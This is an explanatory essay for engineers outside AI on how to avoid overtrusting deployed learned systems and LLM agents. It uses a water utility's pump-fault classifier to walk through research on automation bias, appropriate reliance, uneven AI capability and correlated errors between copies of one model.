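# How Engineers Outside AI Can Avoid Overtrusting Deployed AI Systems

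## What overtrust is and how it arises in engineering work

Overtrust is the belief that a system is more reliable at a given task than it is. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have written about trust in machines since the 1970s, mostly among pilots, ships' officers and process operators. The problem now affects a much larger group, because civil, mechanical, electrical and software engineers with no training in artificial intelligence choose AI products, connect them to plant and networks, and sign off their output. Knowing the plant well only partly protects these engineers. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, can lead knowledgeable people to make serious and even obvious mistakes.

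### Learned systems, language models and agents

Most control software in a plant follows rules that someone wrote. An engineer can open the program of a pump station's controller, find the line that stops the motor when a bearing passes 90 °C, and know what will happen at 91 °C. A learned system has no such line, because its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a training program adjusted until the system's outputs fit the example data. Those numbers also determine how the system responds to readings that were not in the examples.

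A large language model (LLM) is trained on text to generate text, code or commands in response to an input. Its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* mentions this in its guidance for plant owners. The American and Australian governments' cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote the guidance with seven partner agencies in 2025. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes such as pumps, turbines and signals.

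An AI agent is an LLM connected to software tools that carry out its output as actions, such as running a command or changing a setting. The agencies define agents more broadly, to include programs that combine other kinds of machine learning. A wrong command from an agent may take effect before anyone reads it, whereas a wrong sentence from an LLM does no damage until someone acts on it.

People who work with a system have a mental model of it, which is their understanding of what it does, how it works and when it fails. The model need not be detailed to be useful. A driver who knows that brakes fade on a long descent has a useful model, even if they know nothing about friction materials. A mental model causes problems when it is based on a different kind of machine, for instance when an engineer expects a learned system to fail the way a relay does.

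### A water utility with 200 pumps

Suppose a water utility runs 200 pumps, each with sensors for vibration and temperature. The utility buys a classifier, a system trained to sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. Once a week, the classifier reads the sensor data and labels each pump as either developing a fault or not. It produces 200 outputs a week, or 10,400 a year, which is too many to confirm by taking pumps apart. Later, the utility adds an LLM agent that uses these outputs to draft work orders for the maintenance crew. The utility's managers are considering whether to let the agent change pump settings as well.

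The agencies' guidance works through a similar fictional case, a system meant to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, passed the guidance on to its readers. The guidance also sorts AI uses by the Purdue model, a standard layering of industrial networks that runs from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Fault prediction usually sits at level 3, the site-wide supervisory layer, while LLMs usually sit at the business levels and work on data exported from the plant. An agent that drafts work orders fits that pattern, but one that changes a pump's speed is acting on the physical process from the business levels.

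### Trust and reliance

Researchers use separate words for what people believe about a system and whether they act on its output, because the two often don't match. A planner at the utility may believe the classifier but ignore it because the crew has no free day for a month. Another planner may think the classifier is poor but follow it because the utility has stopped every other form of inspection.

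*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of trust. It defines trust as the attitude that another party, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. Drawing on social psychology, the paper describes how beliefs about the system shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in their own skill can each break the link between trust and reliance. For an engineer, the underlying belief is the useful part because evidence can correct it. An engineer overtrusts a system when they overestimate how often it is right in a specific setting, such as on a particular kind of pump under particular conditions.

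*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives a practical reason to distinguish trust from reliance. It reviews 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice, and concludes that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. People may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or they may have to rely on one they distrust. If the utility's staff said in a survey that they trusted the classifier, its managers would still not know how many wrong outputs the crew had acted on.

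Behaviour can go wrong in two directions, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse in a 1997 paper on the use and misuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that could have helped. Researchers studying AI advice have since adapted these terms to single decisions, where overreliance means accepting a wrong output and underreliance means rejecting a right one. For the pumps, that gives four kinds of mistake.

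| Classifier's output | True state of the pump | Crew's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault developing | Healthy | Accepts | Overreliance: the crew strips down a sound pump |
| No fault | Fault developing | Accepts | Overreliance: the pump runs until it fails |
| Fault developing | Fault developing | Rejects | Underreliance: the pump fails after a warning |
| No fault | Healthy | Rejects | Underreliance: the crew spends an inspection on a sound pump |

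Accepting a false "no fault" is probably the easiest of these to overlook, since the crew accepts it by doing nothing. Lee and See cite a similar case at sea, in which the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

A crew that accepted every output of a fairly accurate classifier would make few mistakes overall but catch none of the classifier's errors. Raees and Papangelis describe such people as merely complying with the system. They use a definition of appropriate reliance from earlier work, which requires a person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A general change in attitude will not give the crew the first ability, discrimination. If the crew becomes warier of every output, it will accept fewer wrong outputs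 but also reject more right ones.

Lee and See use the related term specificity for how much a person's trust varies with the system's function, its mode and the moment, rather than attaching to the system as a whole. An operator with specific trust might believe the classifier about a pump that has run steadily for years but doubt it about one that came back from a rebuild last week. A colleague who makes no such distinction could have the same average level of trust and would still send the crew to different pumps.

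### Why the aim is not minimal reliance

Telling engineers to rely on learned systems as little as possible would replace overtrust with distrust. Lee and See plot trust against capability, with a diagonal where the two match, overtrust above it and distrust below it, and they describe harms from both. In one of their examples, some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefit of having them. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse most often to false alarms, which often occur because designers did not consider how rare the fault was when they set the alarm's sensitivity. A planner who has sent crews to three healthy pumps in a row may understandably ignore a fourth alarm, even if that pump is about to fail and flood a street.

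Underreliance also does more harm as AI systems improve, and they have improved fast lately. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the most quoted measure of this progress. METR, an independent evaluator, times skilled humans on a set of tasks and defines an AI agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In May 2026, when it added an early version of the model Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. An engineer who last tried an LLM on a long piece of code in early 2025 and gave up has a badly outdated idea of what LLMs can do and will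 reject a good deal of sound work.

The same measurements don't justify trusting models in general. A model succeeds only about half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, a rate no water engineer would accept from a valve. Failures are also spread unevenly over tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A user could not have told from a task's length which group it belonged to. METR's tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The record is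 weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful. Deciding whether a noisy pump can wait until spring has no automatic check either, though that doesn't prove a model would do it badly.

An engineer's reliance on a system should match how reliable it is at the particular task, and should change when that reliability changes. For the utility, this could well mean relying heavily on the agent to write a clear work order and hardly at all on its recommendation for how fast a pump should run.

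### Integrators, reviewers and operators

Overtrust causes harm in different ways depending on a person's role. An integrator chooses the system and connects it to everything else. At the utility, this is the control engineer who selected the classifier, set its alarm threshold and decided what appears on the screen. A reviewer approves the system's outputs before they take effect, as the maintenance planner does with the agent's draft work orders. An operator acts on the outputs, as the technician does by driving out to the pump or staying at the depot. In a small utility, one person may do all three jobs in a single week.

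A reviewer who overtrusts the system approves a bad work order, and an operator who does skips an inspection that the pump needed. Each mistake causes harm in one place, and the next person may catch it. The integrator's overtrust affects all 10,400 outputs a year, including those that careful reviewers and operators handle.

Suppose the integrator believes that the classifier almost never misses a fault. The integrator drops the monthly round with a handheld vibration meter because it duplicates the classifier's work. The screen shows a green or red light for each pump but no vibration trace, because the integrator expects nobody to need one. The staffing plan allows the planner two minutes per work order. These would all be good engineering decisions if the belief were true. If it is false, a technician who suspects a problem with pump 117 has no trace or recent hand reading to check, and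 the planner has no time to ask. To an observer, both now overrely on the classifier, but they may not overtrust it, since the design has left them little else to rely on.

Parasuraman and Riley call it automation abuse when designers automate functions, and managers install the result, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is left with whatever work the automation doesn't do. They point out that abuse can promote disuse as well as misuse. At the utility, an integrator who believes that every alarm from the classifier is worth having will set the threshold low. The crew then gets many false alarms and learns to ignore the red lights. So overtrust during design can cause underreliance in the field, and a manager who sees only the underreliance may order the crew to trust the system more.

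Official guidance can have gaps of this sort too. In the agencies' generator example, the only risk listed is that poor prediction could lead the owner to replace equipment too early. The example omits the risk that the system will miss a failure, although the same guidance warns elsewhere that operators may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it. An integrator who used the example as a template would plan for false alarms but not for missed failures.

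Lee and See describe how people also form trust in automation from reputation and gossip, without direct experience of it. In one experiment they cite, people responded more slowly to warnings once false alarms occurred, but hearsay that understated how often false alarms happened counteracted the slowdown. The integrator who tells a training session that the classifier "hardly ever gets it wrong" is supplying similar hearsay, with more authority than most. Lee and See note that people trust engineers more for the education and regulation behind the role than for what they know of the individual. A technician may therefore reasonably take the engineering department's approval as evidence about the classifier. If that approval was based on the supplier's brochure, the technician is relying on the brochure too, with no way of knowing it.

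Overtrust can also arise when the integrator and the reviewer each treat the other as a safeguard. The integrator may accept a weaker system, expecting a reviewer to catch its errors, while the reviewer approves quickly, assuming the integrator must have tested it.

The information the integrator passes on matters as much as the integrator's own beliefs. Lee and See list three kinds of information on which trust in automation can rest: performance (what the system has done so far and how dependably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The integrator can ask the supplier about all three. The technician mostly sees performance, and the record is incomplete because a false "no fault" goes unnoticed until the pump breaks down. If the supplier designed the classifier for constant-speed pumps and half of the utility's pumps run at variable speed, the technician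 can learn of the mismatch only from the integrator or from a run of failures.

The integrator's judgement matters more when the agent can act without review. While the agent only drafts work orders, a planner reads each one before anything happens to a pump. Once the agent is allowed to change settings itself, the planner no longer reviews each change. The last human judgement before the pump changes speed is then the integrator's decision to grant that permission, perhaps made months earlier. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators are aware of them.

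## Why skilled people accept wrong machine advice

Researchers who study automation bias divide the mistakes it causes into two types. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. At the water utility, a technician who misses a hot bearing because the screen shows a green light for that pump makes an omission error. A technician who strips down pump 117 because its light is red, even though a handheld meter shows normal vibration, makes a commission error.

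In both cases, better evidence was available. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was accessible. A technician with no meter and no access to the bearing might make the same decisions and be just as wrong, but that would not be automation bias.

### The flight-simulation experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on both types of error in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes the design. Eighty undergraduates each sat alone at a simplified flight simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes. Their most demanding task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red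 zone. There were 100 of these events over the session.

Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to another six, so it was right on 88 of the 100. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so students could get the right answer by looking at the gauge.

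Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 65% of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

Yet these students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. A survey of their trust would have made them look too sceptical. Students who thought the aid erred more often did follow fewer of its wrong instructions. But following wrong instructions was more strongly correlated (0.66) with feeling that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints.

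The aid still did more good than harm. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, compared with 83.68 for unaided students. The aided group got about 11 more events right where the aid was right, and about six fewer where it was wrong. If they had relied just as heavily on an aid that was right on fewer than about 80% of events, they would have done worse than the unaided group. An integrator can therefore be right to install a system even though it makes users miss things they would otherwise have seen.

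Professional pilots, like students, have followed wrong automated advice in simulators. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a test in which pilots flew simulated trips with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine when the alert system falsely reported a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. In an earlier simulation, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, 75% of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist wrongly advised it, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

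The pilots who answered the questionnaire knew the rule and had broken it about an hour earlier. Teaching them the rule again would probably not have helped much.

### Attention and constant reliability

Skitka's own explanations are mostly social and motivational. She told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts. Her team also suggested that people make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer, and that they tend to obey a computer as they would an authority.

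*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research and bases its explanation on attention. An operator usually has several things to do at once. When automation does one of them well, the operator checks it less and spends the time on tasks that still need a person. Weeks without a failure seem to confirm that checking was unnecessary, so the operator checks even less and is not watching when the automation finally fails. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of this process. They conclude that both affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove complacency.

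The best-known evidence that people miss more automation failures when reliability is constant comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). They had people do a tracking task and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults. For some participants, the automation caught the same proportion of faults throughout. For others, it alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes. People caught about 33% of the faults that the automation missed when its reliability was constant, compared with about 82% when it varied. People who only had to monitor the gauges caught nearly all of them, which suggests that the other tasks were drawing attention away.

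Engineers normally, and rightly, want a component to perform the same way every week, but steady performance also leads people to stop checking. If the classifier has been right about pump 117 for two years, a technician has little reason to check the pump with a meter, and so is unlikely to notice when the classifier is wrong.

But competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) that found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer in an X-ray image or interpreting a heart trace. The effort of checking may also matter in single tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort,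 and those with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in computational pathology, finds conflicting results in earlier work and suggests that the effect depends on the task. In one experiment, pathologists did not give in to wrong advice more often under time pressure, but when they did, their estimates were further off. Giving the planner more time per work order may therefore reduce the size of mistakes without reducing their number.

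Adding a second person doesn't reliably help either. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as the individuals did. Some participants also heard an explanation of omission and commission errors before they started. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the explanation had no effect on omissions. That difference makes sense if the two errors have partly separate causes. A person can question a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to be careful when an alarm is missing.

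### Radiologists and the limits of experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects people from wrong AI advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting what a breast image shows. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

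| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI bias may impair accuracy*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they were right more than twice as often as the novices, but they were still wrong on more than half of those images.

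These figures are weak evidence of how often radiologists go wrong in a clinic. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the AI was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the readings and that 12 errors in 40 is far above the rate of systems in clinical use. The study also had no readings without advice, so we can't tell how much wrong advice hurt accuracy and how much right advice helped. If the novices would have got 60% right by themselves, for example, then wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and right advice raised it by 20.

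In a smaller experiment on brain scans, wrong AI advice had no overall effect on very experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 cases with and without AI. In some cases, the AI marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the false findings. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each group contributed only 30 such readings per condition, so a few more readers could change the result.

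Both image experiments deal mainly with commission errors, and experience may not help as much with omission errors. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. They caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI failed to mark when they read without AI, and 39% when they read with it. Skitka's unannounced gauge events showed the same pattern, but this study tested working screening staff. The sample was again small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors. Jovchevski and colleagues also mention an older aviation finding that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

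The evidence is more encouraging for experts doing work they care about. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) sorts experiments on AI advice by participant and task. Many of those that found automation bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in questions such as whether a stranger would commit another crime. Seven experiments used experts on tasks that matched their real work. Three of these found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. The survey attributes the difference to the online participants' lack of incentive to review the advice properly.

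*What is Human in Judgment?*, a 2026 comparison of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, also found a difference between groups, with members of the public following wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment tested only for commission errors (acting on wrong advice), so the cadets' caution might not have helped if the AI had missed something.

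A maintenance planner is more like the experts in the survey than like an online worker, because the planner knows pumps and has to deal with the consequences of a flood. This is a reason to expect less bias than the headline figures suggest. But the planner also sees the same system every week among a dozen other duties, and short experiments with attentive volunteers don't reproduce those conditions.

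### Physicians who saw the contrary evidence

In two experiments with 223 physicians, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether people learn when a machine's advice is wrong by seeing the results of following it. They told the physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. An AI system had labelled each of 60 fictitious patients as highly or weakly sensitive to the drug. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient had recovered.

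The labels were meaningless. In the experiment with 105 physicians, the drug worked equally well for everyone, and 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. In the experiment with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues used the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct rating.

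| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled weakly sensitive | Right answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians treated more of the patients the AI had labelled as sensitive, and came to believe that the drug worked better for them. They also failed to notice that the useless drug had no effect on anyone.

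Of the 223 physicians, only the 105 who tested the working drug rated the AI's reliability. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Neither these ratings nor the physicians' general attitudes towards AI predicted how they used the drug.

The treatment rates suggest how this could happen to a conscientious doctor. Each physician saw 30 patients with the "highly sensitive" label and, at a treatment rate of 89%, left only about three untreated. That is far too few to show how many would have recovered anyway. A physician could see little more than that about 70% of treated patients got better. The average ratings for these patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to that 70%. Vinas and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people bias the evidence they get by using the treatment where they expect it to work.

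The utility could easily make the same mistake. If the crew opens only the pumps that the classifier flags, it learns how many of those were faulty but almost nothing about the pumps with green lights. A year of such inspections could raise everyone's confidence in the classifier without testing whether it misses faults.

The physicians in the experiment lacked much of what they would know at work, including patient histories and whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that participants probably assumed it had been validated, and that they might have weighed the outcomes more seriously if the system had been labeled "experimental". The study also relied on an online platform and the participants' own word that they were doctors. I expect the effect to be weaker in practice, but the feedback problem does not depend on these details, because it arises whenever the advice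 determines which outcomes people see.

### Experiments on engineers

Researchers have run fewer such experiments on engineers than on pilots and doctors, and the existing ones measure somewhat different things. In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) gave AI assistance to teams working on an engineering design problem. The assistance improved the early results of weak teams but lowered the results of strong ones, which had more to lose by following mediocre advice.

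*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2023), the usual reference for programmers, found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant used a version of OpenAI's Codex that is now several generations old, so its rate of security flaws is no guide to current models. But the misplaced confidence has also turned up with later models. In 2025, METR timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they estimated that it had made them 20% faster. METR has since said that newer tools probably do speed developers up, but that doesn't show that developers have become better at judging the help they get.

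Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how using an AI assistant affects people's ability to check its work. They asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. A programmer who can't debug the code has little evidence to weigh against an assistant's claim that it works.

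None of these experiments is as clean as Skitka's, which had a known number of wrong instructions and a gauge beside each one that was always right. The work on pilots and radiologists is still the best guide for control-room staff and maintenance planners. Wrong advice from a language model also misled physicians with 20 hours of AI training, so such training does not make doctors immune.

### When following the machine is reasonable

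Following a system that is usually right can be a sensible choice even when its advice turns out to be wrong. Suppose the planner judges the state of a pump correctly from its vibration trace 90% of the time, the classifier is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the planner is right in 4.5% of cases (0.90 × 0.05), and only the classifier is right in 9.5% (0.10 × 0.95), so the classifier is right in about 68% of disagreements. A planner who always defers to the classifier will be wrong in nearly a third of disagreements, but would be wrong more often by never deferring.

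Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the system without consulting accessible contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person has taken in that evidence and follows the system anyway. They consider a similar objection, that strong automation bias hardly exists. On this view, people who give up their own judgement may lack confidence in it, and deferring to a system with a good record is rational.

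They reply that a person's confidence doesn't settle whether their trust is justified, because someone can be unsure of themselves and still trust a system more than its performance warrants. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. An AI system scores the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contained too few people with this kind of income, but defers to it because it has generally been accurate. If the decision turns out wrong, they argue, we can justly call it biased.

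I think the example succeeds, but it depends less on the outcome than they suggest. The officer ignored a known weakness of the system, which would have been a mistake even if the applicant had later defaulted. The pump example can show the same thing. Suppose the classifier is right only 70% of the time on pumps just back from a rebuild, and the planner knows this. Only the planner is right in 27% of cases and only the classifier in 7%, so when they disagree the classifier is right only about 21% of the time. Deferring to the classifier was sensible for the ordinary pump but is a bias here, although a planner who defers and is wrong makes the same visible mistake in both cases.

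Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it clearly outperforms people on a task they cannot check at all or within a reasonable time.

An experiment therefore can't establish bias just by showing that people follow bad advice. Participants also need contrary evidence that they can reach with reasonable effort and have reason to think is better than the advice. The researchers need to know how people perform without the advice, because people make mistakes unaided too, and they need to count the cases in which following it helped.

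Skitka's experiment does well by these standards. The students knew that the gauges were infallible and the aid was not, and a comparison group showed that people could respond to the same events without help. The aided students also tracked no better with the joystick than the unaided students, so they seem to have gained nothing by looking at the gauges less, even if they did so to save attention for tracking.

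The mammography experiment is harder to interpret. After ten correct suggestions, a novice had some reason to believe the AI over their own reading, and no reason to expect nearly a third of the remaining suggestions to be wrong. The pathology experiment on time pressure is even less conclusive, though Jovchevski and colleagues use it as their main illustration of strong automation bias. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the 28 pathologists switched from their own assessment to the AI's. Switching made the estimate worse in 38 cases and better in 29. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as bias, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance if switching was about as likely to help as to hurt.

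Better evidence for strong automation bias comes from an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Participants in a game of trust first looked at another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% chose to cooperate without advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. It is less certain that the AI label has a special effect in professional work. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

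The requirement that evidence be accessible also affects who is at fault. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count a case as automation bias if an unreasonable workload or a poor design puts the evidence out of practical reach. A planner at the utility who has two minutes per work order and sees only a coloured light, with no vibration trace, can't fairly be accused of automation bias for approving a bad order. The fault lies with whoever decided that the planner needed no more time or information.

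## How learned systems differ from other engineered components

Engineers outside AI learned to judge reliability by working with bearings, relays and controllers. The habits they formed are usually sound, such as trusting a part under conditions between those tested, or installing two units in case one fails. But each habit depends on a fact about ordinary components that often doesn't hold for learned systems, and an engineer who has relied on the habit for 20 years has no obvious reason to notice.

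### Between the test points

A manufacturer tests a centrifugal pump at perhaps seven flow rates and draws a curve through the results. Engineers trust the curve between those points because pressure changes smoothly with flow. On a smooth curve, halving the distance between test points also cuts the largest error of a straight-line estimate to roughly a quarter.

A classifier that is right at two operating speeds is not guaranteed to be right between them. It could be right about a pump at 1,000 and 1,500 rpm but wrong at 1,200 rpm, where the pipework resonates and the training data contained no examples. An LLM can answer a question well and then give a confident wrong answer when the question is worded slightly differently.

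The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a mathematical account of this unevenness. Gans places every possible task at a position on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a correct answer, which is a number. The AI system knows the answers at scattered points. For any task in between, it draws a straight line from the nearest known answer on one side to the nearest on the other. The true answers wander off that line like a random walk (Brownian motion), so that the variance of the difference between two answers equals the distance between the two tasks. For a task at position x, between known points at a and b, the variance of the true answer around the system's estimate is

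σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The expected squared error is zero at both known points and greatest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. The error at the midpoint therefore rises from 0.5 to 2 when the gap's length grows from 2 to 8.

Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge. The pylons stand for the known points, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, so an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. A person crossing the bridge covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they walk on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they consider anything over 6 metres unsafe, the engineer's average would wrongly reassure them.

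Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It matters for AI because a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, may include one item for each kind of task, much as the engineer counts each span once, while users spend more of their time in the wide gaps. If the known points lie at random, the difference is larger than on the bridge, and the gaps users meet are, on average, twice as wide as the average gap. Gans uses this to explain how managers who buy a system for its benchmark average can disagree with the staff who use it, even when both have judged their own evidence correctly.

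Suppose the builder halves every span, to 1 metre and 4 metres. The average span is now 2.5 metres, and the person crossing experiences 3.4. The bridge meets the 6-metre standard, but the person still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans, and the span they experience is still 36% longer than the average. An AI system with denser knowledge would improve in the same way. Its errors would be smaller overall but just as unevenly spread. Progress would also be slower than on the pump curve, because halving a gap halves the expected squared error, which reduces the typical error by only about 29%.

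The benefit of new pylons depends on where they go. Halving every span takes two extra pylons for each 10 metres of bridge. If the builder put both in the 8-metre span instead, the average span experienced by a person crossing would be about 2.5 metres rather than 3.4. Gans draws the same lesson for AI suppliers, and finds that filling the widest gaps becomes relatively more worthwhile as the average improves. Recordings from the utility's few unusual pumps could help it more than a much larger number of extra recordings from ordinary ones.

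Gans chose the theoretical model's assumptions partly to keep the equations solvable. The model puts all tasks on one line, whereas pumps differ in speed, load, age and mounting at once. Gans shows that with more dimensions, users would still meet the large gaps too often, but the simple error formula would no longer apply. The random walk is rougher than much of the physics in a pump station, so the model may overstate the error for gradual changes, such as those in bearing temperature. The model also rules out sudden jumps and measures errors in numerical predictions, while the classifier gives a yes or no.

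Other assumptions favor the AI system. One is that its known answers are exactly right and that it makes the best possible estimate from them, but real training data includes wrong labels, and real systems may fit it badly. Another is that the known points are equally dense, on average, along the whole line. But a supplier whose customers mostly run constant-speed pumps will have plenty of data for those and almost none for variable-speed ones, so some gaps will persist however much data it collects.

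The 6.8-metre figure also depends on people covering every part of the bridge equally. If nearly all of the utility's pumps are a common type, its staff will spend most of their time on short spans, and the supplier's average could even be too pessimistic for them. The integrator needs to know which spans correspond to the utility's own pumps, and no average can show that.

Some direct evidence shows that AI performance can be uneven across similar tasks. Gans cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. METR also found that GPT-5 performed unevenly on tasks of similar length.

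### Two copies of one model

If each of two pumps is out of action 5% of the time, and their failures are independent, both are out only 0.25% of the time. A second copy of the classifier in the backup control room similarly protects the utility if a server fails, but it doesn't protect against wrong answers. Both copies contain the same weights, the numbers that training adjusted, so they produce the same label when given the same readings.

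Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of its 10,400 outputs a year. Two copies of it would always give the same output, so both would be wrong on the same 520. Two classifiers with that error rate but independent errors would both be wrong on about 26.

Buying the second classifier from another supplier helps, though perhaps less than the engineer expects. Both suppliers may have trained on the same public recordings of failing bearings, or neither may have had data from a pump like number 117. If the classifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will be wrong at the same time on about 174 outputs a year, nearly seven times as many as if the errors were independent. This is common-cause failure, which reliability engineers already look for in shared power supplies and cooling. Shared training data is harder to spot because wiring diagrams don't show it.

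A weakness in the classifier also affects many pumps at once. If the utility has 40 pumps of an unusual design and the classifier can't recognise a certain fault in them, it will miss that fault in all 40. A dozen technicians inspecting the pumps separately would probably miss it in some and catch it in others, and the first catch would alert everyone.
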